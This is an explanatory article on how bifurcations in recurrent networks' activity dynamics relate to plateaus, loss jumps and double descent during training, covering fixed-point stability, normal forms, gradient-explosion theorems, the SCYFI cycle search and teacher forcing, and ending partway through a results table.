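# Bifurcations and double descent in neural network training: what plateaus and second descents say about learned dynamics

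## Recurrent networks, bifurcations and the shapes of loss curves

A recurrent neural network is a neural network whose units feed their outputs back into one another. Its state at each moment depends on its previous state as well as on any input, which suits it to sequences such as speech or sensor readings. Training adjusts the strengths of the connections, called weights, to reduce the loss, which measures how far the outputs are from the desired ones. The loss rarely falls smoothly during training. It may stay almost level for thousands of steps and then drop, or jump and then recover. On data that the network did not train on, it may fall, rise and fall again.

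Some of these shapes coincide with a bifurcation, which is a qualitative change in a system's behaviour as one of its parameters varies. After a slight change in its weights, a network that used to settle to a constant output may hold two memories instead of one, or begin to oscillate indefinitely. Eisenmann, Monfared and colleagues (2023), in *Bifurcations and loss jumps in RNN training*, expect a recurrent network to go through several such changes as it trains from random initial weights to a working solution. Loss curves can also have these shapes without a bifurcation.

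### Activity dynamics and weight dynamics

Two systems evolve during training, on separate clocks. The first is the network's activity. In discrete time its rule is

h(t+1) = F(h(t), u(t); θ),

where h is the hidden state (a list of numbers, one for each unit), u is the input and θ stands for all the weights. In continuous time a differential equation takes the place of the rule. Sussillo and Barak (2012), in *Opening the Black Box*, used a common form of it to reverse-engineer trained networks:

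τ x′ = −x + W tanh(x) + input.

Here x is the state and x′ is its rate of change. The leak term −x pulls each unit back towards zero at a rate set by the time constant τ. The matrix W holds the connection weights, and the S-shaped function tanh keeps each unit's output between −1 and 1. "Activity dynamics" means the behaviour of either equation with the weights held fixed.

The second system is the weights. Under gradient descent, the standard training method, step k changes them by the rule

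θ(k+1) = θ(k) − η ∇L(θ(k)),

where L is the loss, ∇L its gradient (the direction of steepest increase) and η the step size. These are the weight dynamics. Within a single training step the activity may run for hundreds of time steps, and the weights stand still throughout. From the point of view of the activity, then, the weights are parameters that change slowly from outside, and training can carry the network through a bifurcation in the same way as an experimenter who turns a dial.

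Essex, Janson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Memorisation and forgetting in a learning Hopfield neural network* that a learning network, treated as a single system of activity and weights, has fixed parameters and therefore no bifurcations. Bifurcations appear only when one freezes the weights at the values they have reached and lets the activity evolve over a separate time variable. The stage of training is then the one parameter that varies.

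They applied this to an 81-unit Hopfield network, which has symmetric connections and stores patterns as resting states. It learned six patterns by a Hebbian rule, which adjusts each connection according to the joint activity of the two units it links. All 3,240 distinct weights changed at once, along a single path. At first the frozen network had one resting state, at zero. At time 6.5 in a training run of length 6,000, that state lost its stability and two new ones appeared. Two more appeared at about 22.9 and another four at about 35.9. Some memories later vanished. For example, the network had a separate memory of the fifth pattern at time 500 but had lost it by time 2,000. Between times 2,000 and 6,000 the set of memories changed again, although the weights changed rather little. The experiment is evidence that training paths cross bifurcations, but it provides no evidence about loss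 curves because Hebbian learning does not minimise a loss here.

Much of the confusion in this subject comes from words that apply to both the weights and the network's activity. The weights have their own fixed points, such as minima of the loss, and can oscillate from one training step to the next while the activity at each step settles. Conversely, the activity of a fully trained network with constant weights may oscillate forever.

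### Fixed points, eigenvalues and slow points

A fixed point is a state h that the activity dynamics leave unchanged. In discrete time this means F(h) = h, and in continuous time it means the rate of change at h is zero. A fixed point is stable if nearby states move towards it. If the network receives input, the definition assumes that the input is constant, and changing the input generally changes the fixed points.

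Stability depends on the Jacobian, the matrix of first derivatives of the update rule. Entry (i, j) tells how strongly a small change in unit j affects the motion of unit i. For the continuous-time network above it is

J = (W D − I) / τ,

where I is the identity matrix and D is a diagonal matrix of slopes, one for each unit, that record how steep the tanh curve is at that unit's current state. Close to a fixed point, a small disturbance obeys the linear equation that J defines. The eigenvalues of J are the numbers λ for which J merely multiplies some direction by λ, and each one governs an independent pattern of disturbance. In continuous time that pattern evolves as e^(λt). The real part of λ sets its growth or decay and the imaginary part makes it rotate, and since J contains only real numbers, complex eigenvalues come in pairs μ ± iω. In discrete time the pattern is multiplied by λ at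 every step, so what counts is the distance of λ from zero.

In continuous time, a fixed point is stable if every eigenvalue lies to the left of the imaginary axis, which is the stability boundary. In discrete time, the boundary is the unit circle, and a fixed point is stable if every eigenvalue lies inside it (Meijer, 2019, *Bifurcations of Maps*).

Sussillo and Barak trained a recurrent network of 1,000 units to remember three bits, each of which an input pulse could set to +1 or −1. They searched numerically for the trained network's fixed points and found 26. Eight were stable, one for each combination of bits. Most of the others were saddles with a single unstable direction, so activity approaches them from almost every side and leaves along one line. When Sussillo and Barak varied the strength of a pulse, the network's activity passed close to a saddle on its way from one memory to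 the next.

A limit cycle is an isolated closed orbit, meaning that no other closed orbit lies immediately beside it. If the cycle is stable, nearby states converge to it, so the activity keeps oscillating instead of coming to rest.

There are also slow points, where activity moves very slowly without stopping. To find them, Sussillo and Barak minimised q(x) = ½|F(x)|², half the squared speed of the activity, where F(x) now stands for the rate of change x′. Points where q is exactly zero are fixed points. Near a minimum where q is small but positive, activity may linger long enough for the state to serve as a memory for the length of a task.

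### Saddle-node, pitchfork and Hopf bifurcations

Near a bifurcation, a network of any size behaves like a very small system, because disturbances die out or grow at a steady rate in every direction except those whose eigenvalues are at the stability boundary. The small system is described by a standard equation called its normal form. The table gives the continuous-time normal forms beside the discrete-time ones that Hazelden and Shea-Brown (2026) use in *Center-Manifold Reduction of Learning at Bifurcations* to study training. In each case, the bifurcation happens as the parameter β rises through zero.

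| Bifurcation | Continuous time | Discrete time | Critical eigenvalue (continuous; discrete) | What appears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saddle-node | y′ = β − y² | y → y + β − y² | 0; 1 | one stable and one unstable fixed point |
| Pitchfork | y′ = βy − y³ | y → (1 + β)y − y³ | 0; 1 | two stable fixed points, as the old one turns unstable |
| Hopf (Neimark–Sacker in discrete time) | r′ = βr − r³, φ′ = ω | r → (1 + β)r − r³, φ → φ + ω | ±iω; e^(±iω) | a closed orbit of radius √β |
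| Flip | none | y → −(1 + β)y + y³ | none; −1 | a cycle that alternates between two states |

For β > 0, the saddle-node system dy/dt = β − y² has fixed points at +√β and −√β. The derivative of β − y² is −2y, so +√β is stable and −√β is unstable. The two points meet when β falls to zero, and no fixed points remain below zero. A network that goes through this bifurcation gains or loses a memory. Just after the loss, activity still slows down near where the fixed point used to be, in a region called the ghost. Passing through it takes about π/√0.01, or 31 time units, for β = −0.01 and about 314 for β = −0.0001.

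The pitchfork bifurcation depends on symmetry. A single unit with feedback, τ x′ = −x + w tanh(x), has a fixed point at zero with eigenvalue (w − 1)/τ. Once w exceeds 1, zero becomes unstable and two stable fixed points appear, which are mirror images because tanh(−x) = −tanh(x). A small constant input breaks this symmetry, and a saddle-node bifurcation then replaces the pitchfork. Beer (2021), in *The Global Structure of Codimension-2 Local Bifurcations in Continuous-Time Recurrent Neural Networks*, therefore counts only the saddle-node and the Hopf as the bifurcations of fixed points to expect in continuous time when a single parameter varies and there is no special symmetry. The first bifurcation in the Hopfield network was a pitchfork because that network has the symmetry.

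A Hopf bifurcation needs at least two dimensions because the activity has to circle a point. It happens when a complex pair of eigenvalues crosses the stability boundary and a limit cycle appears or disappears. The table shows the supercritical case. When β is below 0, every disturbance spirals in to rest. When β is above 0, small disturbances spiral out and large ones spiral in until both reach a stable cycle of radius √β, so the oscillation grows from zero amplitude as β increases.

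Reversing the sign of the cubic term gives the subcritical version. According to Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Hopf bifurcation*, before the crossing an unstable cycle surrounds the fixed point and shrinks onto it. After the crossing, no stable state is nearby, and the activity moves to a distant one, which need not be an oscillation.

### A two-unit network that begins to oscillate

Take two units. Each excites itself with strength a. The first excites the second with strength b, and the second inhibits the first with the same strength:

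τ x₁′ = −x₁ + a tanh(x₁) − b tanh(x₂)

τ x₂′ = −x₂ + b tanh(x₁) + a tanh(x₂)

The state (0, 0) is always a fixed point. The slope of tanh at zero is 1, so in units of 1/τ the Jacobian there has diagonal entries equal to a − 1, with −b at the top right and b at the bottom left. Its eigenvalues are (a − 1) ± ib, so the self-excitation a controls growth and the cross-connection b controls rotation. With b = 0.5, one rotation takes 2πτ/0.5, or about 12.6τ.

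Suppose training raises a from 0.9 to 1.1. At a = 0.9 the real part is −0.1, so over one turn a disturbance shrinks to e^(−0.1 × 12.57), or about 0.28, of its size. The network's activity oscillates a few times and dies out. At a = 1.1 the real part is +0.1, and a disturbance grows about 3.5-fold per turn. The growth stops because tanh flattens out as activity increases, which weakens the effective self-excitation until it only just balances the leak.

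The size of the resulting cycle follows from the next term in the expansion of tanh. If one replaces tanh(x) by x − x³/3 and averages over a turn, the distance r from the origin obeys approximately

τ r′ = (a − 1) r − (a/4) r³.

This is the Hopf normal form with a negative cubic term, so the bifurcation at a = 1 is supercritical and the new cycle is stable. Its radius is 2√((a − 1)/a), which is about 0.6 at a = 1.1.

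*Nonlinear dynamics in neuromorphic photonic networks* (Morison, Singh and colleagues, 2024) simulates an optical circuit with the same pattern of weights, using cross-connections of +1 and −1, but with a different S-shaped function. In this circuit, a stable limit cycle also replaces the resting state once the self-feedback is strong enough.

A computer does not solve the differential equation exactly. The simplest method, forward Euler, moves the state in a straight line for a short time, here 0.1τ, and then recomputes the direction. That turns the network into a discrete-time system whose eigenvalues are 1 + 0.1(a − 1) ± 0.05i, and the relevant boundary is now the unit circle. The pair reaches it when

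(1 + 0.1(a − 1))² + 0.05² = 1,

which gives a ≈ 0.9875. The shift has a simple geometric cause. A straight step along the tangent of a circle ends slightly outside the circle, so each Euler step adds a little outward motion, and the leak has to exceed the self-excitation by a small margin to cancel it. Between 0.9875 and 1 the differential equation describes a network that comes to rest, and its simulation oscillates.

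| Self-excitation a | Size of a small disturbance after one turn, exact | The same, in steps of 0.1τ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| 0.99 | 0.88 | 1.03 |
| 1.10 | 3.5 | 4.1 |

Larger steps move the boundary further. With a step of a full τ, the leak cancels the old state and the rule becomes x → W tanh(x), a common form of discrete-time recurrent network. The eigenvalues at the origin are then a ± ib, and they reach the unit circle when a² + b² = 1, which here means a ≈ 0.866. *Adaptive Neural Oscillator* describes a pair of tanh units of this form, with weights that amount to a rotation multiplied by a gain. The pair's output is quasi-periodic, meaning that the state moves around a closed curve without repeating a point. If the angle per step is close to a simple fraction of a full turn, the state may instead lock into a repeating sequence, as Meijer explains. Most machine learning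 networks run in discrete steps, so the unit circle is the boundary to check, even if the model was first written as a differential equation.

### Limits of the eigenvalue test

Researchers who follow a network through training sometimes report that a pair of eigenvalues has come close to the imaginary axis. This doesn't establish a Hopf bifurcation, because the pair can stop short of the axis or turn back. If training halts at a = 0.97 in the two-unit network, a disturbance keeps about 69% of its size over each cycle, and modest noise would keep the units ringing indefinitely. The output would look like an oscillation even though the only attractor is a resting state. Establishing a crossing requires finding the pair on both sides of the axis for the same fixed point.

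An eigenvalue near the boundary does not always indicate oscillation. A real eigenvalue of −0.01/τ belongs to a pattern that decays over about 100τ without oscillating. This is slow memory, useful for holding on to an input, and if the eigenvalue reaches zero, the likely outcome is a saddle-node or pitchfork bifurcation. Because its connections are symmetric, Essex and colleagues' network has only real eigenvalues at its fixed points and cannot oscillate. An automatic search can also mistake real eigenvalues for a sign of oscillation. Beer's algebraic condition for a Hopf bifurcation holds whenever two eigenvalues add up to zero, which includes real pairs such as +0.3 and −0.3 as well as purely imaginary pairs, so Beer has to remove the real pairs by hand.

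Even after a genuine crossing, the nonlinear terms determine whether there is a stable cycle, an unstable one or, in special cases, no isolated cycle at all. In *Generative System Dynamics in Recurrent Neural Networks*, Casoni, Guidi and colleagues (2025) built networks of the form x′ = tanh(Ax), without a leak, in which the weight from unit i to unit j is the negative of the weight from j to i. The eigenvalues of A therefore lie on the imaginary axis. For two units, they proved that a certain quantity is constant along each orbit, so every starting state follows its own closed curve. They call these curves limit cycles, but the curves form a continuous family and so are not isolated. A small disturbance moves the network to a neighbouring curve, where it stays, whereas a network with a stable limit cycle would return to its old amplitude.

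Some oscillations begin without a complex pair of eigenvalues crossing the imaginary axis, and the two-unit network can produce one. If a continues to rise with b still at 0.5, the cycle grows squarer and slower. Near a = 1.94, four saddle-node bifurcations each create a pair of fixed points on the cycle, and the activity comes to rest at one of the four stable points. Training that lowered a from 2 to 1.9 would therefore start a full-sized oscillation abruptly. At the transition, the eigenvalues at the origin would be about 0.94 ± 0.5i, far from the imaginary axis, and the vanishing fixed points would each have one real eigenvalue at zero.

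These events are global bifurcations, because they involve a whole orbit and not just the neighbourhood of one point. Beer traces two more in small continuous-time networks. In a homoclinic bifurcation, the path that leaves a saddle returns to the same saddle, which typically creates or destroys a cycle with a very long period. In the other, two cycles, one stable and one unstable, appear together where there were none.

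A simpler mistake is to examine the eigenvalues of the weight matrix W instead of those of the Jacobian, which also depends on the leak and the slopes of the units. At a = 0.9, W has eigenvalues 0.9 ± 0.5i, yet the network is stable. Beer's networks use the logistic function instead of tanh. Its slope is never more than ¼, so the same pattern of weights could not destabilise a fixed point before a reached 4. Training can also shift the biases, the constant inputs to the units, and push units towards the flat ends of their curves. That changes the Jacobian without changing W, and may cause a bifurcation that no plot of W's eigenvalues would reveal. The two sets of eigenvalues agree only in special cases, such as the map x → W tanh(x) at the origin.

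Linearizing a network around a fixed point can still predict its behavior outside the range where the approximation is guaranteed to hold. Sussillo and Barak trained a 200-unit network to produce a sine wave at any of 51 frequencies, and for every frequency they found a fixed point in the middle of the orbit with exactly two unstable directions. The imaginary part of the corresponding eigenvalue pair agreed closely with the target frequency, although the activity ran far from the fixed point. They could check this agreement because they could observe the oscillation directly. When the eigenvalues are the only evidence of oscillation, it takes little compute to freeze the weights, start the network from several states and see whether the activity settles.

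### Plateaus, spikes and double descent

The horizontal axis of a loss curve shows training steps or epochs (complete passes through the training data), not the time over which the network's activity evolves. A network whose activity oscillates can therefore have a flat loss curve, and the loss can swing up and down during training even if the network's activity always comes to rest.

A loss curve's meaning also depends on whether it records training loss or test loss. Training loss uses the examples that drive the weight changes. Test loss, or test error if one counts wrong answers, uses examples the network has not trained on. Gradient descent is designed to reduce only the training loss, and test loss can get worse while training loss improves.

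In the first of three easily confused loss curves, the loss drops, stays nearly level for a long stretch, called a plateau, and drops again. People sometimes call the later drop a "second descent", though the loss has not risen in between. Some plateaus have a counterpart in the activity dynamics. In *On the Dynamics of Learning Time-Aware Behavior with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2023), progress on one part of the task stalled while two fixed points remained stable. Hazelden and Shea-Brown trained one recurrent network to imitate another and saw the loss fall sharply close to a pitchfork bifurcation. But feedforward networks have plateaus too, and they have no activity dynamics in which a bifurcation could occur.

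A loss spike is a sudden rise in the loss within a few training steps, usually followed by a recovery. The broader term "loss jump" covers sudden changes in either direction. A saddle-node bifurcation that destroys a memory can cause a sudden rise, because the outputs that relied on the memory all fail together. An overly large training step can also cause one.

In the third shape, called epoch-wise double descent, the test error falls, rises over many epochs and falls again. The rise is slower than a spike, and the training loss often keeps falling throughout. Under gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with infinitely small steps, the training loss can never rise, because the weights always move downhill on it. A hump in the training loss is therefore a different phenomenon from a hump in the test error, even when the two curves look alike.

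The term "double descent" first referred to test error plotted against model size, as Mikhail Belkin and co-authors used it in 2019. As the number of parameters grows, the error first falls, then rises to a peak around the size at which the model can only just fit all its training data, and then falls again. Later that year, Preetum Nakkiran and co-authors showed the effect in a range of deep networks. They also reported it for a single network over the course of training, which led to the distinction between model-wise and epoch-wise double descent. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, traces the effect itself back at least to work by Manfred Opper and co-authors in 1989.

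Each point on a model-wise curve is a separate network trained from scratch, so the second descent cannot mark a moment when a network began to compute differently. Wilson also reproduces the model-wise curve with linear regression on random features, a model with no hidden state that could settle or oscillate.

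## Proofs that bifurcations change the training gradient, and tests of those proofs

Gradient descent relies on small changes in the weights causing only small changes in the loss. Doya (1991), in *A Study of Learning Algorithms for Continuous-Time Recurrent Neural Networks*, pointed out that this assumption fails at some bifurcations. At a saddle-node or subcritical Hopf bifurcation, the network's output and error can change abruptly. Doya trained small networks to generate waveforms and sometimes saw the error rise sharply during training.

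Doya argued that training must cross a bifurcation to learn most interesting tasks, even though bifurcation points fill no volume in the space of possible weights. With small random weights, Doya's oscillator network has a single resting state, at zero, which attracts all activity. A network that starts this way has to pass through a bifurcation to gain several stable states or a limit cycle. Doya therefore described learning an oscillator as a Hopf bifurcation and warned that in the worst case training would never converge.

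### One unit with two stable states

A year later, *Bifurcations in the learning of recurrent neural networks* (Doya, 1992) reduced the problem to a single unit. According to Eisenmann and colleagues, this was the first work to point out that even one unit with an S-shaped output function can go through a saddle-node bifurcation as training adjusts a parameter. They add that the output then jumps from one value to another, so the target may lie in the gap and be impossible to reach.

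Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio (2012), in *On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks*, took up Doya's example. The unit feeds back into itself with a fixed weight of 5 and has an adjustable bias b:

x(t+1) = 5σ(x(t)) + b.

If σ is the logistic function, which rises from 0 to 1 and has slope σ(1 − σ), saddle-node bifurcations occur where 5σ(1 − σ) = 1, at b ≈ −2.66 and b ≈ −2.34. Between these values the unit has two stable states separated by an unstable fixed point, and outside them it has only one stable state.

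The output can also change suddenly inside the interval, without any bifurcation. At b = −2.5 the stable states are at about −1.78 and +1.78, and the unstable point that divides them is at 0, so a unit that starts at x = 0.1 ends up near +1.78. At b = −2.55 the dividing point has moved to about 0.20, and the same starting state leads to about −1.90. All three fixed points still exist with the same stability, but the starting state is now in the other basin of attraction (the set of starting states that lead to a given stable state).

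Pascanu and colleagues therefore conclude that crossing a bifurcation is neither necessary nor sufficient for the gradient to explode. The unit bifurcates at only two values of b, but a starting state can change basins across a range of values. A bifurcation also has no effect on learning if the activity stays in the basin of a stable state that the bifurcation does not change.

### Cliffs in the loss

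The usual way to compute the gradient of a recurrent network is backpropagation through time, which applies the chain rule backwards along the sequence. A weight's effect at step k reaches the loss at step t through the product of all the Jacobians in between. Such a product can shrink towards zero or grow enormously. For a single linear unit with x(t) = wᵗx(0), the derivative with respect to w is

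t wᵗ⁻¹ x(0).

After 50 steps this is about 0.29x(0) at w = 0.9, 50x(0) at w = 1 and 5,300x(0) at w = 1.1.

The second derivative grows in the same way, so the slope of the loss also changes abruptly. Pascanu and colleagues plotted the error of a single nonlinear unit that has to reach a given value after 50 steps. The error surface over the plane of w and b has a gently sloping floor with a steep wall beside it. A gradient step from the wall can move the weights far across the floor and undo earlier learning.

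Their remedy was gradient clipping, which shortens any gradient longer than a set threshold and keeps its direction. Doya's dissertation had already suggested limiting the speed of weight changes, because the computed sensitivities can grow exponentially while a trajectory is unstable. Pascanu and colleagues tried clipping on music and text prediction, and in most cases both training and test error fell. On the Nottingham music collection, for example, the training loss fell from 3.67 to 3.21 and the test loss from 3.80 to 3.48. Because the training loss fell too, they infer that clipping solves an optimisation problem rather than merely preventing overfitting. The result is consistent with cliffs in the loss surface, but it does not show whether bifurcations or basin boundaries produced them.

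### Gradients in a piecewise-linear network

A link between bifurcations and jumps was thus plausible but unproven, and Ribeiro and co-authors had looked for one without success. Eisenmann and colleagues obtained proofs by choosing a recurrent network that is easier to solve. Without external input, its rule is

z(t+1) = A z(t) + W max(0, z(t)) + c.

Here z is the hidden state. The diagonal matrix A determines how much of its own state each unit keeps, W holds the connections between units, and c holds the biases. The function max(0, z), called a rectified linear unit (ReLU), keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero.

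As long as no unit changes sign, this network is linear. The state space of M units therefore splits into 2ᴹ regions, each with its own constant Jacobian J. Within a region, the only candidate for a fixed point is

z* = (I − J)⁻¹ c.

z* is a real fixed point if it lies in the region it was computed for. Otherwise it is "virtual", and the activity never rests there.

The regions allow bifurcations that smooth networks don't have. In a degenerate transcritical bifurcation, a fixed point or cycle goes to infinity as one of its eigenvalues tends to 1. In a border-collision bifurcation, a fixed point or a point of a cycle reaches the border between two regions, where the activity of one unit is zero. The fixed point or cycle may then change stability, or it may meet another fixed point or cycle, and both disappear.

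By **Theorem 1**, when a stable fixed point or cycle goes through a degenerate transcritical bifurcation, the norm of the loss gradient tends to infinity for every starting state in its basin.

A single unit with positive activity and the rule z → az + 1 shows the mechanism. Its fixed point is 1/(1 − a), which is stable for a between 0 and 1, and the derivative of the fixed point with respect to a is 1/(1 − a)². As a rises from 0.9 to 0.99, the fixed point rises from 10 to 100 and the derivative from 100 to 10,000. In a larger network, the matrix (I − J)⁻¹ replaces the factor 1/(1 − a) and grows without limit as an eigenvalue of J approaches 1. Activity that starts elsewhere in the basin converges to the fixed point, and its derivatives converge to those of the fixed point.

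The proof takes the sequence length to infinity. On a finite sequence, the gradient is large but finite. For example, if the single unit starts at zero and runs for 100 steps at a = 1, the derivative of its final state is 4,950.

**Theorem 2** concerns border-collision bifurcations, where the gradient tends to zero. A connection multiplies the activity of the unit it comes from. At the border that activity is zero, so a slight change in the connection has no effect to first order.

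One example is a unit that follows z → 0.5z + c when z is positive and z → 2z + c when z is negative. For positive c, it has a stable fixed point at 2c and an unstable one at −c. As c falls to zero, the two points meet at z = 0, and for negative c neither exists and the activity goes to minus infinity. Just before the collision, the derivative of the stable point with respect to the slope 0.5 is 4c, which vanishes together with c, so this part of the gradient gives no sign that the loss is about to jump.

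The proof of Theorem 2 shows that some components of the gradient vanish, but not that the whole gradient does or that training must stall. The theorem includes biases among the parameters, but the proof differentiates only with respect to entries of A and W that act on the unit at the border. In the one-unit example, the derivative of the stable point with respect to c stays at 2 up to the collision.

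A vanishing gradient need not make the loss jump either. Eisenmann and colleagues explain that whether the loss jumps depends on the activity dynamics on both sides of the bifurcation. If a fixed point loses stability at the border, small differences in activity start to grow, and the gradient explodes immediately afterwards. Their corollary extends Theorem 2 to the degenerate flip bifurcation, in which an eigenvalue of a fixed point reaches −1, because this bifurcation always coincides with the border collision of a cycle of two states. Both theorems hold for any number of units and when the network receives inputs.

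Eisenmann and colleagues acknowledge that none of these proofs covers Hopf bifurcations. The argument behind Theorem 1 does not apply to them because the matrix (I − J)⁻¹ diverges only if an eigenvalue of J equals 1. A complex pair e^(±iω) on the unit circle contributes a factor of 2 − 2cos ω to the determinant of I − J. This factor is about 0.24 for ω = 0.5, so the fixed point still moves smoothly as the weights change. Any gradient explosion would have to come from the motion around the fixed point, which the theorem does not cover. The same gap exists for the closest piecewise-linear counterpart, the centre bifurcation, at which closed curves fill a whole neighbourhood of the fixed point.

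### Listing every cycle during training

To test the theorems on a network in training, one needs a list of its fixed points and cycles at each stage. Numerical searches such as Sussillo and Barak's find fixed points only approximately and do not look for cycles. Eisenmann and colleagues wrote an algorithm called SCYFI, short for "Searcher for Cycles and Fixed points", which uses the fact that the network is linear within each region. A search for a cycle of k states goes as follows:

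1. Choose k regions at random and assume that the successive states of the cycle lie in them.
2. Solve the resulting linear equation, which gives one candidate cycle.
3. Check the sign of every unit in every state. If all the states lie in the assumed regions, the cycle is real.
4. If they do not, assume instead the regions in which the computed states actually lie, and solve again. After a set number of failures, start from a new random choice.

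The eigenvalues of the product of the Jacobians at a cycle's k points determine its stability. If a cycle appears, disappears or changes stability between two training steps, the network has gone through a bifurcation, and the eigenvalues and the positions of the cycle's points identify its type.

Step 4 makes the search practical. A cycle of k states in a network with M units could pass through about 2ᴹᵏ combinations of regions. In two-unit networks, the number of combinations SCYFI examined before finding a cycle grew only about linearly with k. For fixed points planted in networks with typical weights, this number grew about quadratically with M. Eisenmann and colleagues can prove such slow growth only for special choices of weights. A search of limited length may therefore miss a cycle, but every cycle it reports is exact.

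### Loss jumps in trained networks

In the simplest test, Eisenmann and colleagues trained a network to reproduce a cycle of 16 states. They let training change only two parameters, so they could plot the loss as a surface over those two parameters. The bifurcation curves that SCYFI found ran along the steep edges of this surface. In two training runs from different starting points, the loss jumped and the gradient norm suddenly increased as soon as the parameters crossed one of the curves.

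The next test used membrane voltage recordings from a rodent's cortical neuron as it fired. The network had 6 latent states (the variables it carries from one time step to the next), a layer of 20 hidden ReLU units, and 272 trainable parameters. Its state space had 2²⁰, or about a million, linear regions. In the well-trained network, SCYFI found a stable cycle of 39 states, which corresponded to the neuron's spiking. A blind search for that cycle would have had about 2⁷⁸⁰ combinations of regions to check.

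The loss curve of this network had several steep jumps, which SCYFI traced to bifurcations. Eisenmann and colleagues show one upward jump in detail. Shortly before it, the network had already produced voltage traces similar to the recorded ones. A degenerate transcritical bifurcation then sent its states towards minus infinity, and the network lost the behaviour it had learned. A jump in the loss curve therefore does not always mark a new ability. The Hopfield network of Essex and colleagues also lost memories abruptly at bifurcations.

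Eisenmann and colleagues trained a network with 9 latent states and 124 parameters on simulated data from a mathematical model of a regularly spiking neuron. At one of the jumps in the loss, the network changed from a fixed point to cyclic behaviour through a border-collision bifurcation, not a Hopf bifurcation. A smaller network with 5 units, trained on a cycle of two states, acquired its cycle through a degenerate flip bifurcation, which also coincided with a jump in the loss.

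### How teacher forcing avoids a bifurcation

Teacher forcing trains a network by feeding it the correct values in place of its own. Doya used it in 1991 while a network was memorising a waveform, replacing the feedback from the output unit with the desired signal. Afterwards Doya restored the feedback, and the network had to sustain the oscillation unaided. Pascanu and colleagues say that teacher forcing starts the model in the right dynamical regime and the right region of state space.

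Generalised teacher forcing mixes the two sources. Before each time step it replaces the network's state z by

(1 − α) z + α z̄,

where z̄ is the state that the data imply and α is a number between 0 and 1. A disturbance in the network's own state shrinks by the factor 1 − α in each step, in addition to whatever the network does with it. Every Jacobian in the gradient acquires the same factor.

This lets us rule out a degenerate transcritical bifurcation, which requires an eigenvalue of 1. Let r be the sum of the norms of A and W, which limits how much the network can stretch a disturbance in one step. Eisenmann and colleagues prove that if r is greater than 1, any α above 1 − 1/r keeps all the relevant eigenvalues below 1 in magnitude. For example, if r = 1.25, any α above 0.2 is enough. If r is at most 1, any positive α is enough.

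They compared two runs in which a 10-unit network learned a two-dimensional cycle. Without forcing, the loss jumped several times at bifurcations, despite gradient clipping. With forcing at α = 0.1, the loss curve was smooth and ended much lower. This agrees with the theorem, but it is only a single pair of curves.

However, the theorem applies only to the forced network. Its proof bounds the eigenvalues of (1 − α)J, not those of J. With α = 0.25, an eigenvalue of 1 in the free-running network becomes 0.75 during training. The proof does not rule out the weights passing through a bifurcation of the free-running network, so a smooth loss curve under teacher forcing is weak evidence that the free-running activity dynamics stayed the same.

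Eisenmann and colleagues also tried crossing bifurcations quickly instead of avoiding them. Under their look-ahead rule, training takes a step ten times as long as the current one if that step would move the network away from a stable fixed point. In a proof of concept with six runs on electrophysiological recordings, the loss fell faster on average with the rule than without it.

### Why small effects accumulate near the stability boundary

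Hazelden and Shea-Brown approach the same question with smooth networks and sequences of finite length, and they include the Neimark–Sacker bifurcation that the earlier theorems leave out. Let β be the distance past the bifurcation, as in the normal forms, and let y(t) be the network's displacement from the fixed point along the critical direction. The normal form gives a rule y(t+1) = g(y(t), β). The sensitivity s(t), the derivative of y(t) with respect to β, then obeys

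s(t+1) = g_y s(t) + g_β,

where g_y and g_β are the derivatives of g with respect to y and β. Each time step passes on the fraction g_y of the old effect and adds a new contribution g_β.

Far from the bifurcation, g_y might be 0.9, so old contributions fade within a few dozen steps. At a bifurcation with a real eigenvalue of +1, g_y is 1 at the fixed point, so old contributions don't fade. If the contributions stay bounded and don't cancel, s(t) grows in proportion to t.

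For the linear part of the pitchfork, y → (1 + β)y, the exact solution is

s(t) = t(1 + β)ᵗ⁻¹ y(0).

At β = 0 the sensitivity after 100 steps is 100y(0). At β = −0.1 it peaks at about 3.9y(0) around the tenth step, then decays. The training gradient depends on the whole sequence, so Hazelden and Shea-Brown also calculate the norm of s over all T time steps. At the bifurcation this norm grows as T^(3/2), because the sum of t² up to T grows as T³, so doubling the sequence length makes the norm about 2.8 times as large. For T = 100 the norm is about 570y(0) at the bifurcation, compared with 16y(0) at β = −0.1.

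In the saddle-node normal form, β is added directly at every step, so the sensitivity grows even if y starts at zero. Past the bifurcation, the nonlinear terms limit this growth as the activity settles on a new fixed point or orbit. The sensitivity of the piecewise-linear unit with slope a = 1 grew even faster, roughly as t²/2, because its activity increased without bound and so did each new contribution to the sensitivity.

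### The update collapses onto one or two directions

A gradient step depends on how the loss would change if each unit's state changed slightly at each time step, and on how those states depend on the weights. The sensitivity matrix S describes the second relationship, with a row for every unit at every time step of every training example and a column for every weight.

Near a bifurcation, the state is approximately the fixed point plus y(t)v, where v is the critical direction. The weights influence y(t) mainly by changing β. In that case, every row of S is a multiple of one vector, the gradient of β with respect to the weights, so S has rank one. The training gradient can then move the weights only forwards or backwards along that vector, whatever errors the network makes. At a Neimark–Sacker bifurcation, the critical eigenvalues form a complex pair whose directions span a plane, so the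 training gradient can move the weights in two directions.

Hazelden and Shea-Brown call this approximation center-manifold reduction of learning. The centre manifold is the curve or surface on which the slow activity near a bifurcation takes place. Their theorem limits the relative error of the approximation to at most

η + (M₁ + M₂/m) / ‖s‖.

The number η accounts for the curvature of the manifold and shrinks as the activity stays closer to the fixed point. M₁ accounts for effects of β that the normal form omits, M₂ accounts for the effects of all other combinations of weights, and m measures how strongly the weights can move β. The sensitivity s grows near the bifurcation and divides every term except η, so the approximation improves there. It fails if the training examples keep the activity far from the fixed point, or if another bifurcation is close enough to make M₂ large.

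To test this, Hazelden and Shea-Brown built networks of 32 tanh units with 1,056 weights and biases, and planted one of five bifurcations in each. Four are those in the table of normal forms. The fifth is the transcritical bifurcation of smooth systems, y → (1 + β)y − y², in which two fixed points meet and exchange stability. They spread the critical direction over all the units and coupled it weakly to the rest of the network. They ran each network for 1,024 time steps from two starting states and computed S for the last six steps. They repeated the measurement at 14 distances from the bifurcation and with five random seeds. They derived the prediction from the eigenvectors and the normal-form dynamics alone, without fitting it to the measured S.

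The table gives the averages at the smallest distance, 0.0002. The effective rank is roughly the number of directions that account for most of the sensitivity.

| Planted bifurcation | Predicted number of directions | Measured effective rank | Error in the predicted S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pitchfork | 1 | 1.04 | 0.7% |
| Transcritical | 1 | 1.00 | 0.8% |
| Saddle-node | 1 | 1.01 | 3.3% |
| Flip | 1 | 1.07 | 8.4% |
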